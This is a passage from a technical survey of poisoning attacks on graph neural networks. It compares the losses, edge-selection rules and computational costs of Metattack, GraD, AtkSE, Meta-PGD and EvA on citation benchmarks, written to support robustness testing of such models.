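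Some newer kinds of attack still use pseudo-labels. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) studies an attacker who wants a model to fail after it has to "unlearn" some of its training data. The loss combines the error after unlearning with a second term that keeps the attack stealthy. Both terms use a surrogate's predictions in place of the missing labels, but this surrogate trains on a graph that already contains the attacker's injected nodes, whereas Metattack's trains on the clean graph.

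### Why true labels do not always help

On Cora-ML at 5%, the oracle is clearly weaker than Meta-Self, with 95% confidence intervals of 20.5–21.5% for the oracle and 23.5–25.5% for Meta-Self. At 10% the two are indistinguishable. The oracle should be at least as strong as Meta-Self, since it differs only in having correct labels.

Zügner and Günnemann ranked the attacks across nine combinations of graph and victim model. The oracle had the best average rank at budgets of 5% and 10%, but Meta-Self did better at 1%, with an average rank of 2.7 against the oracle's 3.5.

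The oracle is the same attack with perfect labels. It still picks edges one at a time, relies on a linear surrogate and uses cross-entropy as its loss. Any of these could stop it from making good use of the labels, and cross-entropy is the most likely cause.

Let $p$ be the surrogate's confidence in a node's label, meaning the probability it gives to that class. The node adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, and by the chain rule its contribution to the gradient is

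$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial A}=-\frac1p\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial A}.$$

The factor $\partial p/\partial A$ measures how much each link changes the node's confidence. Cross-entropy multiplies it by $1/p$, so a node with a confidence of 0.1 gets four times the weight of a node at 0.4. But with seven topics, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/7, so a node at 0.1 is already misclassified. Lowering its confidence further cannot add an error, whereas the node at 0.4 may still be correctly classified.

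Liu and colleagues describe how this can trap the attack. Suppose there are two classes, and removing one edge lowers the model's confidence in the correct class from 0.7 to 0.2 for the node at one end but leaves it at 0.6 for the node at the other. The first node is now misclassified, so the attacker should move on to the second. Cross-entropy instead gives the first node three times the weight of the second, and the imbalance grows as confidence in the first node's correct class falls further.

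The factor of four is a little misleading, because it compares equal changes in probability. A link acts on the node's scores, the numbers that go into the softmax, and the same change in score moves a probability of 0.1 less than one of 0.4. If $z_y$ is the score of the labelled class, then $\partial p/\partial z_y=p(1-p)$, and the slope of the cross-entropy becomes

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z_y}=-\frac1p\,p(1-p)=-(1-p).$$

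The node at 0.1 now has a slope of size 0.9 and the node at 0.4 has one of size 0.6, a ratio of only 1.5. The bias remains and is much stronger against nodes the model classifies confidently. A node at 0.99 has a slope of size 0.01, a ninetieth of the slope at 0.1.

This would explain the oracle's poor result on Cora-ML. With true labels, the nodes that the surrogate misclassifies on the clean graph start with low confidence, so they have large weights from the first flip, even though attacking them is useless. With pseudo-labels, every node starts as "correct" because its label is the surrogate's own first choice. Meta-Self therefore starts without this problem, though it develops one as the attack succeeds. The explanation also fits the oracle's weak average rank at 1%, since wasted flips matter more when the budget is small. A direct test would be to run the oracle with a loss that does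 not favour misclassified nodes and see whether the true labels then help.

### GraD removes the weight

Liu and colleagues' attack, GraD (short for "gradient debias"), cancels the factor $1/p$. They multiply each node's cross-entropy by its current confidence and treat that multiplier as a constant when differentiating. The gradient becomes

$$p\cdot\Big(-\frac1p\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial A}\Big)=-\frac{\partial p}{\partial A}.$$

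Using $-p$ as the loss gives the same gradient, so in practice the attacker just deletes the logarithm. Summed over the nodes, this loss differs only by a constant from the sum of $1-p$, which is the expected number of errors if the model drew each prediction at random from its own probabilities. That is much closer to the attacker's goal than a sum of logarithms, to which a single node can contribute without limit.

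Liu and colleagues say that GraD gives all nodes equal importance, which is true per unit of probability. The slope with respect to the scores, however, is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero at both ends. This matches their measurements, in which the largest gradients came from the least confident nodes under cross-entropy, but under GraD came from nodes of middling confidence, whose predictions are the easiest to change.

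The GraD paper's printed loss and selection rule have conflicting signs. The attacker is meant to minimise the loss, $p$, but the rule adds absent links with a positive gradient. An implementation that followed both literally would add links that make the model more confident in its labels.

GraD otherwise keeps Metattack's linear surrogate and pseudo-labels. At a 5% budget, it lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora, a smaller citation graph related to Cora-ML, from 81.7% to 71.4%, while Meta-Self lowered it to 75.8%. Accuracy on Citeseer was 55.8% under GraD and 60.4% under Meta-Self, and on PolBlogs it was 69.5% and 75.8%. On Cora-ML, GraD lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than Meta-Self.

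GraD's advantage mostly carried over when the victim was a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, or GraphSAGE, which combines a node's features with a summary of its neighbours'. But the gain shrank to 0.2 points against a GAT on Citeseer, and GraD was 1.9 points weaker than Meta-Self against GraphSAGE on PolBlogs.

Yoon and colleagues later ran both attacks at 5% and found almost no difference. A GCN on Cora kept 76.8% accuracy under GraD and 76.9% under Meta-Self. On Citeseer, GraD was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 66.4% compared with 65.9% under Meta-Self. However, Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected component of each graph, which for Citeseer has 2,110 nodes, while the main results of Liu and colleagues use all 3,312. Each team was also promoting its own method. The argument for removing the weight is sound, but a gain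 of four or five points can't be relied on.

### Margin losses

Another approach considers how close each node is to being misclassified. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class, so it is positive for a correct prediction and negative for an error. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) used the margin to study where attacks use their budget.

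They ran evasion attacks, with the weights fixed and the true labels known. On PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, they attacked a one-layer GCN with a budget of 1% and found that maximising cross-entropy used much of the budget on nodes whose margin was already negative. In some runs the accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its clean value, even though the cross-entropy rose throughout.

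Geisler and colleagues propose that a loss for global attacks should give no reason to keep attacking a node that is already misclassified, and should favour the correctly classified nodes closest to the decision boundary. They prove that a greedy attacker who follows such a loss causes the largest possible number of errors if the attacked nodes do not influence one another and the number of flips needed to change a prediction depends only on the size of its margin. Under these assumptions, the attacker first causes the errors that need the fewest flips.

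Cross-entropy fails the first of these conditions. The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, meets the first because it stops increasing once a node is misclassified, but it fails the second. Its slope is the same for every correctly classified node, so an attacker maximising it may use up the budget on confident nodes without changing any prediction. Masked cross-entropy, which averages cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes, meets both conditions when there are two classes.

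Masking worked well in greedy attacks but hardly at all in projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts fractional edge flips for many node pairs at once. Once a node is misclassified, the flips to its edges no longer receive any gradient, but the step that enforces the budget keeps shrinking them. Eventually the node is classified correctly again, and the attack has to return to it.

The tanh logit margin avoids this by pushing each node a safe distance past the boundary. For a node with label $y$, the attacker maximises

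$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\ne y}z_c-z_y\Big).$$

The expression is near $-1$ for a node classified correctly by a wide margin and near $+1$ for one misclassified by a wide margin. Because the value levels off, pushing a node that is already badly misclassified further from its true class barely increases the loss. Summed over all nodes, the loss is roughly the number of errors minus the number of correct predictions.

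The table shows the size of each loss's slope with respect to $z_y$ for a single node when there are two classes, so a confidence below 0.5 means the node is misclassified. It leaves out the averaging factor in masked cross-entropy.

| Confidence in the label | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | GraD | Tanh logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
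| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

GraD and the tanh margin have the same general shape, but the tanh margin concentrates far more on the boundary.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) also uses the probability margin, $\max_{c\ne y}p_c-p_y$. The softmax flattens this loss at both ends, so it needs no tanh. With two classes the margin equals $1-2p_y$, which is the GraD loss up to a constant and a factor of two. With more classes the two losses can differ, because the margin depends only on $p_y$ and the probability of the most likely other class, whereas GraD lowers $p_y$ regardless of which classes gain the probability.

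On Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues compared the losses in a greedy attack at a 5% budget. The accuracy of a GCN fell from 82.7% to 77.1% under cross-entropy, 75.7% under Carlini–Wagner, 71.7% under the tanh margin and 71.3% under masked cross-entropy, so changing the loss alone roughly doubled the drop in accuracy. The differences shrank at large budgets, where a smooth margin loss that favours confident nodes did particularly well. Geisler and colleagues guess that an attacker who can make many flips should start with the hardest nodes.

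These results come from models with fixed weights, and the proof does not carry over to poisoning. In poisoning, every flip changes the shared weights, so the nodes influence one another, and a node that the attacker has just pushed over the boundary may cross back when the surrogate is retrained. This is a reason to prefer the tanh margin to a mask in Metattack, even though Metattack is greedy.

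Mujkanovic and colleagues tested poisoning directly, attacking a plain GCN and seven defended models. Their strongest global poisoning attacks were mostly Metattack or a PGD version of it, run with the probability margin or the tanh margin. They also object to cross-entropy in general, because a higher value does not reliably mean a stronger attack. But their attackers knew the victim model and the true labels. A gray-box attacker would have to compute the margins from pseudo-labels and might gain less from them.

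### Changing the surrogate's own loss

Metattack favours links that touch a labelled node because of how the surrogate trains. Neither GraD nor a margin loss changes that training, and GraD shares this bias. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment on Citeseer, GraD joined a labelled node to an unlabelled one 175 times on average and two unlabelled nodes 0.5 times, compared with 177.5 and 0.5 for Metattack. Metattack's preference weakened when Yoon and colleagues labelled a larger share of the graph.

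Their attack, Metacon, adds a term to the surrogate's training loss that covers the unlabelled nodes. The attacker's own loss remains cross-entropy on pseudo-labels. Since the unlabelled nodes have no true labels to fit, the extra term is contrastive, meaning that it trains the model to tell nodes apart. At each training step the surrogate makes predictions on the current graph and on a randomly altered copy with some edges missing. Let $q_u$ be the vector of class probabilities for node $u$ on the current graph and $r_u$ the one on the altered copy, and let $\cos$ stand for the cosine similarity of two such vectors. The term for node $u$ is

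$$\ell(u)=\ln\Big(1+\frac{b_u}{a_u}\Big),\qquad a_u=e^{\cos(q_u,r_u)},\qquad b_u=\sum_{k\ne u}\big[e^{\cos(q_u,r_k)}+e^{\cos(r_u,r_k)}\big].$$

The loss $\ell(u)$ is small when the two predictions for $u$ agree and differ from the predictions for other nodes. The surrogate minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\sum_{u\in U}\ell(u)$, where $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added sum. A link between two unlabelled nodes now changes the training loss and therefore the model's weights, so its score includes its effect on training as well as on prediction.

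This version, Metacon-S, compares every pair of nodes and needed 22.4 GB of memory on Cora, against 5.5 GB for Metattack. Metacon-D, which works on the columns of the prediction matrix (one per class) instead of pairs of nodes, needed 6.3 GB. Its loss keeps the predictions for the two graphs close, makes each class's probability vary across nodes so that the nodes do not all get the same prediction, and discourages the columns from rising and falling together.

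Covering the unlabelled nodes is not enough by itself. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with one that trained the surrogate to reconstruct the graph's edges, the attack on Citeseer was weaker and left the GCN with 70.2% accuracy instead of 65.9%. They argue that the extra task has to resemble classification. They support this by proving that the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy for a linear GCN with balanced classes and one further assumption about the average predictions.

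At a 5% budget, Metacon-D reduced a GCN's accuracy to 75.3% on Cora and 63.9% on Citeseer, compared with 76.9% and 65.9% for Metattack. On Cora-ML the difference was 0.7 points, about the size of the standard deviation over five runs. Against a GAT on PolBlogs, Metacon-D was 1.2 points weaker than Metattack. Metacon made more flips between unlabelled nodes, as intended, but spreading flips more evenly lowers accuracy by only another point or two. The PGD attack with cross-entropy spread its flips much more evenly, with about two thirds between unlabelled nodes, but did not reduce accuracy on Cora.

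Even the small gains may overstate the method's advantage, because Yoon and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and the share of dropped edges by grid search, while the competing attacks used their published settings.

### Which loss to use

The right loss depends on what the test is for. For comparison with published results, it is Meta-Self with cross-entropy, which should be named in full because "Metattack" can also mean Meta-Train. The two variants differ by 2.5 points on Cora-ML at 5%, and by more on Citeseer.

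Running several losses and keeping the model's worst result at each budget shows how fragile the model is. Mujkanovic and colleagues do this across all their attacks. Meta-Self with a tanh or probability margin is the best place to start, and GraD is easy to add because it only requires removing a logarithm. Meta-Train is worth including at budgets near 10%. Metacon can wait because it needs more tuning for a smaller expected gain, but it changes a different part of the attack and could be combined with any of the other losses.

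A tester on a public benchmark has the true test labels and may use them in the loss, preferably a margin loss rather than cross-entropy. This measures the worst case, and the tester should not report it as a gray-box attack. Picking the strongest of several losses by test accuracy also uses those labels. For a gray-box test, the tester has to fix the loss in advance or choose it using labelled nodes set aside beforehand.

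The same caution applies to claims about a defence. If a defended model beats a plain GCN by two or three points under Meta-Self with cross-entropy, that lead is smaller than the extra damage Liu and colleagues caused on Cora and Citeseer by changing only the loss. A convincing evaluation would also attack the defended model with at least one margin loss.

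## Turning gradients into added and removed edges

The meta-gradient gives the slope of the attacker's loss for a tiny change in each link, but the attacker can only add or remove whole links. The attack therefore needs a rule for choosing 399 flips from 3.9 million slopes. Metattack does this greedily by making the flip with the highest score, retraining the surrogate and repeating. The main alternative is to relax the graph, allowing fractional links throughout the search and converting them to whole ones at the end.

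### Why a slope can misjudge a flip

Suppose the attacker makes several flips at once. Let $d_i$ be 1 if flip $i$ adds a link and $-1$ if it removes one, and let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss for that pair, so that $d_ig_i$ is the score from Algorithm 1. To second order, the change in the loss is

$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx\sum_i d_ig_i+\frac12\sum_i k_{ii}+\sum_{i<j}d_id_j\,k_{ij},$$

where $k_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to pairs $i$ and $j$.

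The scores account for only the first sum. The second is the discreteness error, which arises because the slope changes as a link goes from absent to present. In the three-node example, this error was the difference between the increase of 0.20 predicted from the slope and the actual increase of 0.28. The third sum covers interactions between flips. An attack with 399 flips has 399 terms in the second sum and 79,401 in the third, so even weak interactions can add up.

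Retraining after every flip recovers some of the third sum. Each new gradient comes from a graph that already contains the earlier flips, so the scores include interactions with them. The scores cannot include interactions with later flips, so a greedy attacker will miss two links that do harm only together.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, looked for both errors in a two-layer GCN trained on Cora-ML. At each node they picked, they sampled pairs of possible flips and computed the loss as each flip went from zero to complete. Sometimes the slope indicated that the loss would fall, but the complete flip raised it. In other cases, each flip alone lowered the loss, but the two together raised it. Both errors occurred several times for each node, with the tanh margin and with cross-entropy.

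This shows that the errors exist but not how common they are among all 3.9 million pairs. Two flips at the same node are also more likely to interact than two flips in distant parts of the graph. The weights stayed fixed, so the experiment did not directly test poisoning. Training probably makes the problem worse, since it adds another nonlinear step between the link and the loss.

### AtkSE: better scores for greedy selection

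*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced AtkSE ("attacking by shrinking errors") a year before GraD. AtkSE still makes one flip at a time but uses three corrections to try to choose each flip more reliably.

The first deals with the discreteness error. The effect of adding a whole link equals the area under the slope:

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{uv}}\,dA_{uv}=\mathcal L(A_{uv}=1)-\mathcal L(A_{uv}=0).$$

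AtkSE estimates this area by averaging the slope at link strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and reverses the sign if the link already exists. Doing this for every pair would take far too long, so AtkSE first ranks the pairs by their ordinary scores and keeps the top 64. It changes 16 of these at a time, so each flip requires 20 gradient computations.

In the three-node example with one training step, the slope for link 2–3 rises from 0.20 when the link is absent to 0.36 when it is complete. The average over AtkSE's five points is 0.296, and the true increase is 0.28. The error is therefore 0.016, compared with 0.08 when using the slope at either end alone. The remaining error comes from sampling at the right-hand end of each interval. Sampling at the midpoints (0.1, 0.3 and so on) would take the same number of computations and give exactly 0.28 here, because the slope changes linearly.

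A more serious problem for poisoning is that AtkSE does not retrain the surrogate at the in-between values, so all five slopes use weights learned from the current graph. If the derivative also treats those weights as constants, the average estimates the harm to an already trained model. Link 1–3, which harms node 2 only through training, would then score zero at all five points.

The shortlist can also miss damaging flips, because a pair whose ordinary slope is small never reaches the top 64, however much damage the complete flip would do. Liu and colleagues also argue that candidates in the same batch are unlikely to share a node, because they come from so many pairs. But Yoon and colleagues found that nearly all of Metattack's flips touch a labelled node, and Cora-ML has only 281 of those. If each of 16 candidates touched one labelled node at random, at least two would touch the same labelled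 node in about 35% of batches.

A tester with more computation available could retrain the surrogate on each of the 64 shortlisted graphs, using the same starting weights, and keep the flip that raises the loss most. This captures both the curvature and the effect on training. At one second per training run, 399 flips would take about seven hours.

### Random starting weights and noisy features

AtkSE's second correction deals with the surrogate's random starting weights. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.007 for one edge and about 0.004 for the other, and attacking the first edge did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run, which is what Metattack relies on for each flip, could rank the edges in the wrong order.

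Averaging over several runs would reduce the noise but multiply the training time. AtkSE instead carries over gradients from earlier flips:

$$M_t=\nabla_A\mathcal L_t+0.8\,M_{t-1}.$$

The newest gradient has a fifth of the total weight, and the gradient from three flips ago has about half as much. If successive gradients were independent and had the same average, this weighting would reduce the noise as much as averaging nine training runs, with no extra training.

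They do not quite have the same average, because each flip changes the graph. In the three-node example, adding one link nearly doubled one score and cut another by almost two thirds. The carried-over gradients also make it harder to reverse a recent mistake, because a link that the attack has just added had a positive gradient, which now makes the attack less likely to remove it.

The third correction averages the gradient over five copies of the graph, each with slight noise added to its node features. On Citeseer, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 visibly changed an edge's gradient, although noise this small should not change a paper's topic. A gradient that depends on such small differences may not carry over to a different victim model. Liu and colleagues add the noise to the features because random changes to the edges would mostly link papers on different topics and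 so reduce homophily. They chose the amount of noise for each graph by grid search on a validation set.

The second and third corrections affect only which 64 pairs reach the shortlist. In the published algorithm, the final choice uses the five-point average from the current surrogate, so it still depends on one set of random starting weights.

### How much the corrections help

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a GCN trained on each poisoned graph at a 5% budget. Each of the last three rows omits one correction. Omitting the five-point average also removes the shortlist.

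| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 71.5 |
| AtkSE without five-point average | 74.6 | 75.3 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| AtkSE without earlier gradients | 75.2 | 74.7 | 60.3 | 71.8 |
| AtkSE without feature noise | 74.5 | 75.1 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

Against one victim model, AtkSE beat Meta-Self on all four graphs, by 2.1 points on Cora and 0.9 on Citeseer. Against the other victim, GraphSAGE, the gains were smaller, and on PolBlogs AtkSE was 1.5 points weaker than Meta-Self. Its average advantage over the eight combinations of graph and victim was about 1.3 points.

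On average over the same eight combinations, the attack was 0.9 points weaker without the earlier gradients, 0.8 weaker without the five-point average and 0.5 weaker without the feature noise. Liu and colleagues rank the corrections in the same order. The evidence for this ranking is weak, though, because the differences on individual graphs are often no larger than the spread between runs. On the GCN alone, the five-point average mattered most.

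Peng and Xu later ran AtkSE and Meta-Self at 5% using the original code. Against a GCN, AtkSE was much stronger on Cora-ML, leaving 75.4% accuracy instead of 80.6%, and moderately stronger on Citeseer and PolBlogs. Meta-Self was stronger on Cora, leaving 75.2% instead of 77.2%. AtkSE also barely affected a GAT on Cora, lowering its accuracy from 84.4% to 83.6%, while Meta-Self lowered it to 80.6%. AtkSE is therefore worth running in addition to Meta-Self, but not as a replacement for it.

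### Meta-PGD: choosing all the flips together

Greedy selection commits the attacker to one flip before considering the next. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoid this with Meta-PGD, which combines the meta-gradient with projected gradient descent.

1. Give every pair of nodes a flip probability $P_{uv}$, and form a relaxed graph with entries $A_{uv}+(1-2A_{uv})P_{uv}$. A probability of 0.3 turns an absent link into three tenths of a link and weakens an existing one to seven tenths.
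2. Train the model on the relaxed graph, compute the attacker's loss, and backpropagate through training to every flip probability.
3. Move each probability a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the probabilities onto the budget: clip them to between 0 and 1 and, if they add up to more than $\Delta$, replace them with the closest set that adds up to $\Delta$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.
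6. Use the final probabilities to draw 100 ordinary graphs that respect the budget, and keep the one with the highest attack loss.

Because of the projection in step 4, raising the probabilities of some pairs can lower those of others. Suppose the budget is two flips and four pairs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 2.8. The projection finds the closest allowed set by subtracting 0.2 from each, giving 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. (If this would make any of them negative, those stop at zero and the others lose slightly more.) If the first three now rise by 0.1 each and the fourth doesn't change, the total is 2.3, and the next projection cuts the fourth to 0.125. A few more rounds like this will remove the fourth pair from the attack.

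So Meta-PGD can drop an early choice just because a better use for the budget has appeared, which greedy selection in effect cannot do. Algorithm 1 allows a pair to flip back, but only if reversing that flip has the highest score of all permitted changes. A flip that has become nearly useless but doesn't help the victim will stay in the graph to the end.

A single greedy run at a 10% budget also provides the attacks at every smaller budget, since the tester can stop after any number of flips. Meta-PGD needs a separate run for each budget, but the number of training runs in its search does not grow with the budget. A search of 200 iterations trains the model 200 times, whereas Metattack needs 399 training runs at 5% on Cora-ML.

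Mujkanovic and colleagues report that Meta-PGD is often stronger than Metattack, though their white-box comparison may come out differently in a gray-box test.

The meta-gradient matters at least as much as the relaxation. In Peng and Xu's experiments, a GCN on Cora had a clean accuracy of 82.8%, which Meta-Self reduced to 75.2%. After ordinary PGD attacks, accuracy was 83.7% with the cross-entropy loss and 80.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Replacing greedy selection with PGD therefore does not make up for dropping the gradient through training.

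### How relaxed selection fails

Meta-PGD can stall if all the flip probabilities start at zero. Link 1–3 in the three-node example shows one way this could happen. After 100 training steps, the slope for this link is zero at a flip probability of zero, even though the whole link would do damage, so the gradient doesn't move a search that starts there. At a probability of one half, the slope is about 1.5, and the search moves towards the harmful link.

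Mujkanovic and colleagues deal with stalling by starting the search from a graph that another attack has already poisoned. They needed to do this against ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up version of the graph while it trains, and they started from a graph that Meta-PGD had found for a plain GCN. A tester who has already run Metattack can start from its output in the same way. Starting from a poisoned graph also makes a weak result easier to interpret, because the search has clearly failed if Meta-PGD ends with a lower attack loss than it started with.

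Another problem, the relaxation gap, is that the relaxed graph may behave quite differently from the whole-link graphs drawn from it. With link 1–3 at a probability of one half and 100 training steps, node 2's loss on the relaxed graph is 0.22. A graph drawn at that probability has a loss of 0 half the time and 5.57 the other half, for an average of 2.8. The relaxed loss is far too low here, but it can also be too high when the damage depends on a mixture of fractional links that no ordinary graph can reproduce. Drawing 100 graphs and keeping the best reduces the harm, but the search has still optimised the relaxed loss.

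Rounding to whole links at every step would stop the search from making progress. *Attack by Unlearning* gives the example of an absent link that a gradient step raises to 0.2. Rounding returns it to 0, and the same thing happens at the next step. The attack therefore lets its values accumulate freely, passes them through a sigmoid to keep them between 0 and 1, and converts them to whole links only at the end. The paper describes rounding at every step as standard PGD, but Meta-PGD also keeps its fractional values until the end.

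The random seed can also matter. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PGD against a trained ProGNN and used the resulting graph for poisoning, but the graph did much damage only if they trained the new model with the same seed. They solved this by training several models with different seeds and picking one at random for each PGD step, so that the flips had to work against all of them. They also found that controlling the randomness inside Meta-PGD's training loop sometimes helps, presumably because this makes the gradient more consistent from one step to the next.

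These two pieces of advice conflict. A fixed seed makes the search easier but may produce flips tuned to one particular training run. A tester who fixes the seed during the attack should therefore train the victim with fresh seeds. Otherwise, the measured damage may be partly due to the particular starting weights.

### Adam can weaken the attack

The optimiser that trains the model inside the attack also affects which edges are chosen. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, can weaken Metattack, and that replacing it with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can make the attack stronger. Practitioners usually train GCNs with Adam, so copying the victim's training procedure looks like the more faithful choice, but it may give the tester a weaker attack.

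A likely reason is that Adam removes some of a link's effect on training. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this estimate equals the gradient's size, so the weight moves by the learning rate, and only the gradient's sign affects the step. In the three-node example, link 1–3 reduces the size of the first training gradient from 1 to 0.2 but leaves its direction unchanged. Adam with a learning rate of 0.5 would therefore move the weight to 0.5 with or without the link, and the link's meta-gradient would be zero, compared with 0.20 under gradient descent.

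Later steps restore some of this information because the running estimates then mix gradients from different steps. But the derivative also passes back through the division, which can make it unstable when the estimated size is close to zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues list division by tiny numbers as a common cause of weak attacks and usually fix it by setting a minimum value.

Metattack originally used gradient descent with momentum, which has no such division. If an implementation uses Adam and finds little damage, the tester should repeat the attack with SGD before concluding that the model is robust. The victim can still train with Adam, because the attacker's choice of optimiser affects only the search for edges.

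### Searching without gradients

EvA, short for "evolutionary attack", uses no gradients. It maintains a population of 1,024 candidate attacks, each a list of flips within the budget. In every round, it applies each list to the graph and measures the model's accuracy. It then builds new lists by joining parts of the most damaging ones and replacing a few flips at random. The replacements favour test nodes that the model still classifies correctly. Because EvA evaluates complete sets of whole flips, it has neither a discreteness error nor a relaxation gap, and its measurements include every interaction between the flips.

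EvA's main tests are evasion attacks in the inductive setting. On Cora-ML, a GCN had a clean accuracy of 81.1%. With a 5% budget, PRBCD, a version of PGD that samples blocks of the adjacency matrix to save memory, reduced this to 66.5%, and EvA reduced it to 53.0%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, across their experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by an average of about 11 points more than the best earlier attack.

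Their attacks on single nodes suggest that interactions between flips are an important part of the difference. PRBCD did better than EvA with one flip but worse with two or more. With up to ten flips per node on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed to change the prediction for 16 nodes, and EvA for only two. If misjudged single flips were the main problem, PRBCD should have done worse with one flip as well.

The global results are harder to attribute to gradients, because EvA also changes the objective. It scores each candidate by the model's actual accuracy, while PRBCD has to use the tanh margin. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues kept EvA's improved mutations but went back to an older likelihood-based score, the GCN retained 72.5% accuracy at the 5% budget, a weaker attack than PRBCD. Searching without gradients is therefore no better by itself, and much of EvA's advantage depends on optimising accuracy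 directly.

The advantage also shrinks in the transductive setting, which most poisoning tests use. At a 15% budget on Cora-ML, EvA beat PRBCD by 15 points in the inductive setting but by only about two in the transductive one. Both results are for evasion attacks, so retraining does not explain the difference.

Using EvA for poisoning would require training a model on every candidate graph. With its published settings of 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds, that is 512,000 training runs, or about six days at one second each, although many could run in parallel. One way to reduce the computation would be to start the population from the graphs found by Metattack and Meta-PGD and recombine their flips in a much smaller search. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest combining gradients with evolutionary search in future work.

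## Reducing the time and memory the attack needs

Metattack needs far fewer training runs than an evolutionary search would, but the time and memory it needs still rise steeply with the size of the graph. For a graph of $N$ nodes and a surrogate that trains for $T$ steps, Zügner and Günnemann give the time per flip as order $T\cdot N^2$ and the memory as order $N^2+T|\theta|$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. The $N^2$ memory term comes from storing the matrix of derivatives, and the $T|\theta|$ term comes from storing a copy of the weights from each training step.

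The attack takes only minutes on the usual benchmarks, even though a 5% budget on Cora-ML means 399 training runs of 100 steps. At this budget, Liu and colleagues measured Meta-Self on an NVIDIA V100 GPU at 210 seconds on Cora, 393 on Citeseer, 429 on PolBlogs, and 533 on their slightly larger version of Cora-ML, or about 1.3 seconds per flip. Anyone who only needs these graphs and has enough GPU memory has little reason to approximate the gradient.

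### How the cost grows

Total time grows faster than $N^2$, because a percentage budget allows more flips on a larger graph. PubMed has 19,717 nodes and 44,324 edges, so a 5% budget allows 2,216 flips. If the time per flip grows with $N^2$, the attack that takes nine minutes on Cora-ML would take about 34 hours on PubMed.

Memory is usually a tighter limit than time. At 32-bit precision, one dense $N\times N$ matrix takes 32 MB for Cora-ML, 1.6 GB for PubMed and about 115 GB for a graph of 170,000 nodes. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, two attacks that use dense gradients ran out of memory on OGB-arXiv, a citation graph of about that size.

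An attack also needs more than one such matrix. Geisler and colleagues give about 20 GB for a dense attack on PubMed, 13 times the size of the matrix. Unrolling adds much more. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* reports 22 GB for Meta-Self on the largest connected component of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes and a 25 MB matrix. That is nearly 900 times the size of the matrix, or about nine matrices per training step, probably because automatic differentiation keeps the intermediate results of every step as well as the weights. In practice, then, memory grows more like $T\cdot N^2$.

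Memory use also depends on the implementation. Yoon and colleagues measured only 5.5 GB for Metattack on Cora. At the same ratio of memory to matrix size, PubMed would still need about 350 GB. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary GPU can handle roughly 20,000 nodes, but their only PubMed results come from an approximation.

They also suggest computing derivatives only for promising pairs. Metattack mostly flips pairs that include a labelled node, so one option is to consider only those pairs. On Cora-ML, they make up 19% of all pairs. If PubMed has 20 labelled nodes in each of its three classes, they make up only 1.2 million of its 194 million pairs. This filter would exclude a few of the flips that Metattack normally makes, and it would work badly for Metacon, which is designed to find flips between unlabelled nodes.

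A cruder filter makes the attack much less damaging. To model an attacker who sees only part of the graph, Zügner and Günnemann ran Meta-Self on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes, and therefore 9% of the pairs, then copied the flips into the full graph. At a 10% budget, a GCN misclassified 21.2% of Cora-ML's unlabelled papers, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph. On Citeseer, the subgraph attack barely changed the misclassification rate from 28.5% on the clean graph.

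### Holding the weights constant

The first-order approximation, which keeps only the direct term of the meta-gradient, saves the most computation. The attacker still trains the surrogate for every flip, but computes one gradient with respect to $A$ per flip instead of one per training step. The attacker also doesn't need second derivatives or a record of earlier weights.

The attack has almost no effect if its gradient ignores how changes to the graph alter the trained weights. With a 5% perturbation rate on Cora-ML, the GCN's misclassification rate rose from 16.6% to 17.2%, and on Citeseer it was slightly lower than on the clean graph. Even with 10% perturbations, the misclassification rate on Cora-ML reached only 17.6%, about half the rate under Meta-Self.

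A random attack called DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") does better. It removes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes. It uses the true labels, including those of the test nodes, but no gradients. At 5% on Cora-ML, it raised the rate to 18.0%.

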